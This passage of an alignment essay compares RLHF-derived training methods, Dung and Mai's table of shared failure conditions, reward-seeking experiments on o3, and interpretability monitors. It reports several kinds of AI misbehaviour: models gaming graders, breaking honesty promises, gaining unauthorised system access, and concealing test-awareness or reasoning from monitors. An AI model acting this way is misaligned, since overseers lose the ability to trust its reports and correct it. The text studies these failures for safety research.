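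OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and is testing new ways to teach them the values.

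A new description does not by itself change how a model learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. That could be a weakness if OpenAI trains on these examples, since example quality made a large difference in Anthropic's experiments.

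### Extensions and departures

Most of the newer methods still score a model's outputs and make the high-scoring ones more likely, as RLHF does. In that sense they extend the path RLHF began, though AI feedback and automatic rewards both leave it if the path is defined more narrowly as training on human comparisons.

| Method | What the model learns from | Who or what judges | Reinforces high-scoring outputs? |
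|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Comparisons | People | Yes |
| AI feedback | Comparisons | A model applying written principles | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | People or a model | Yes, with scores implied by the model's own probabilities |
| Automatic rewards | Correct answers or passed tests | A program | Yes |
| Training on reasons | Documents, stories and explained answers | A model that filters and rewrites the material | No, but reinforcement learning follows |

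Training on reasons is the only method in the table that really departs from preference-based training, and it does so only partly. The model learns to predict text, as it did before any safety training, without scores that rank its outputs. But an AI model is still used to select examples that are good enough to train on, and Anthropic follows this stage with reinforcement learning in a range of simulated tasks. Kutasov and colleagues have also used the same dilemmas for reinforcement learning, with similar effects.

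Jan Leike's career is some evidence against lock-in through skills. He helped write the 2017 paper on RLHF, later led OpenAI's work on it, and is one of Kutasov's co-authors. His experience with preference-based training evidently did not stop him from moving to another method, though that method also trains large language models and can use much of the same knowledge.

When chat-based RLHF proved inadequate for models that use tools, Anthropic added other methods within about a year. It kept using reinforcement learning after this fault was known, but that is only weak evidence of lock-in, because nobody had shown that Anthropic could train an equally useful model without it.

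### Why shared failures matter

Developers increasingly rely on several safety methods at once, hoping that one will work where another fails. This helps much less if the methods fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two methods fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail 1 per cent of the time. But if a single cause that defeats both methods accounts for eight of those ten percentage points, both fail slightly more than 8 per cent of the time, and adding the second method reduces the risk by less than a fifth.

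Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. One condition is that safety costs more than developers are willing to pay. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They also considered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. Their judgements on five of the techniques were as follows:

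| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe | May fail |
| Ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Safe | Safe |
| Deception begins early in training | May fail | May fail | Safe | May fail | Safe |
| AI systems collude | Safe | May fail | May fail | Safe | Safe |
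| Emergent misalignment | May fail | May fail | May fail | Safe | Safe |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Safe | Safe |
| Good behaviour in training generalises badly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

AI feedback shares all five of RLHF's weaknesses and adds the risk that the judge colludes with the model it judges. Replacing people with AI judges may therefore make training cheaper without making it much safer. Debate and representation engineering, which reads or alters a model's internal activations, have only one weakness in common, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

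The table records Dung and Mai's judgements and contains no measured failure rates. They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. They judge that debate is not prone to early deception because of mathematical results about ideal debaters, which may not hold for real ones. In the table, they also mark amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

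Dung and Mai did not assess the other new methods. Direct preference optimisation learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so it presumably has the same weaknesses. Where a sound check exists, automatic rewards avoid the difficulty of judging outputs, but a deceptive model could still do well on them. Training on reasons is meant to address bad generalisation, the last condition in the table, which threatens every technique Dung and Mai examined except Scientist AI. Scientist AI is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, which would make companies reluctant to use them.

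The analysis also suggests how path dependence could do harm without blocking change. RLHF, AI feedback and similar methods are cheap partly because they fit companies' existing training sequence. The cost of making a system safe, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax, is therefore partly a switching cost. If companies keep adding whichever method is cheapest, they will tend to collect methods with the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the expensive alternatives, since they face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

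### Models that try to please their grader

RLHF can teach a model to win approval without doing the task. For example, a simulated robot hand learned to only appear to grasp an object. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar tendency in a model trained with automated graders. They call it reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy the grader and one trying to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Asking the model or describing the grader in a prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. They taught one copy that the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred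 another, and taught a second copy the reverse. If the two copies then used different styles, the styles showed whether they were following the grader's preferences or the users'.

The method needed two opposed beliefs because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's wishes, models inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing. The researchers then checked the paired method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

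The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to a supervisor in order to finish a task:

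| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The researchers measure such differences in log-odds, because percentages have little room to change near 0 or 100. For a rate R, the log-odds are ln(R/(1 - R)). The later model's gap is ln(0.87/0.13) - ln(0.09/0.91), or about 4.2, while the earlier model's is about 0.75. The later model was much more honest than the earlier one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it predicted otherwise. A test that happened to reward honesty would have made the later model look safer.

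These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model would behave. The invented documents may also have favoured one party in ways the researchers did not notice. But other models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of that model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

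The result matters for persistence because it suggests that this fault does not depend on human raters. With automated graders, the model no longer has to persuade a tired or inexpert person, but training still rewards it for learning what earns a high score. More varied training may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards scores as well as one with the right aims. In another experiment by Højmark and colleagues, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points, which suggests that cheating makes the problem worse.

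Incidents in 2026 are consistent with this concern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic was running the models without their usual safeguards against hacking. It blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Strong rewards for finishing tasks could produce this willingness to cause harm, but the incidents alone do not establish that they did.

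### Reading activations and written reasoning

Unlike the methods above, interpretability tools and monitors of written reasoning look for evidence of how a model reached an output, which could expose a bad motive behind an output that looks good. Developers now use both on their most capable models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal AI agents. The system starts with probes, which are simple detectors that read activations. A model then reviews suspicious activity, an AI agent investigates further, and people respond to serious cases.

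Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to find out what they are planning. This written reasoning has always been incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of cases, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

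Newer models may reveal even less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop tools that inspect activations directly.

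Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining fully how neural networks work in terms of small components that people can understand. By December 2026 it was giving more attention to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

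Interpretability has therefore gained a practical role as a complement to reward-based training. However, these two teams now give less priority to their most ambitious long-term research. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change to urgent safety needs and the declining value of written reasoning. The faults of reward-based training add to that urgency, so its success may be shaping what interpretability researchers study even as it increases demand for their work.

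The tools are still awkward to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of readings from a sparse autoencoder, many about grammar or other details irrelevant to safety. Researchers there tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation. An AI judge preferred the averaged readings as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time, but they were less useful for telling turns apart.

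*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The reward does not directly require a description to be true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

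This tool is a product of reinforcement learning. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a planned system for the research organisation Transluce that would be one too. The system would learn from many experiments on another model, then from automatically checked rewards, and finally answer questions such as whether that model is cheating on a task. Methods that developers refined to improve AI products can therefore help build tools for overseeing them. In these cases, the reward depends on how accurately the system describes another model, not on whether a person likes its answer.

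Interpretability remains a separate check only if developers are careful about using it in training. If they reward a model for keeping its activations or written reasoning free of warning signs, the monitor becomes another grader, and the model may learn to hide them. Dung and Mai raise this concern about representation engineering, which they think could teach a model to deceive more effectively when developers combine it with training.
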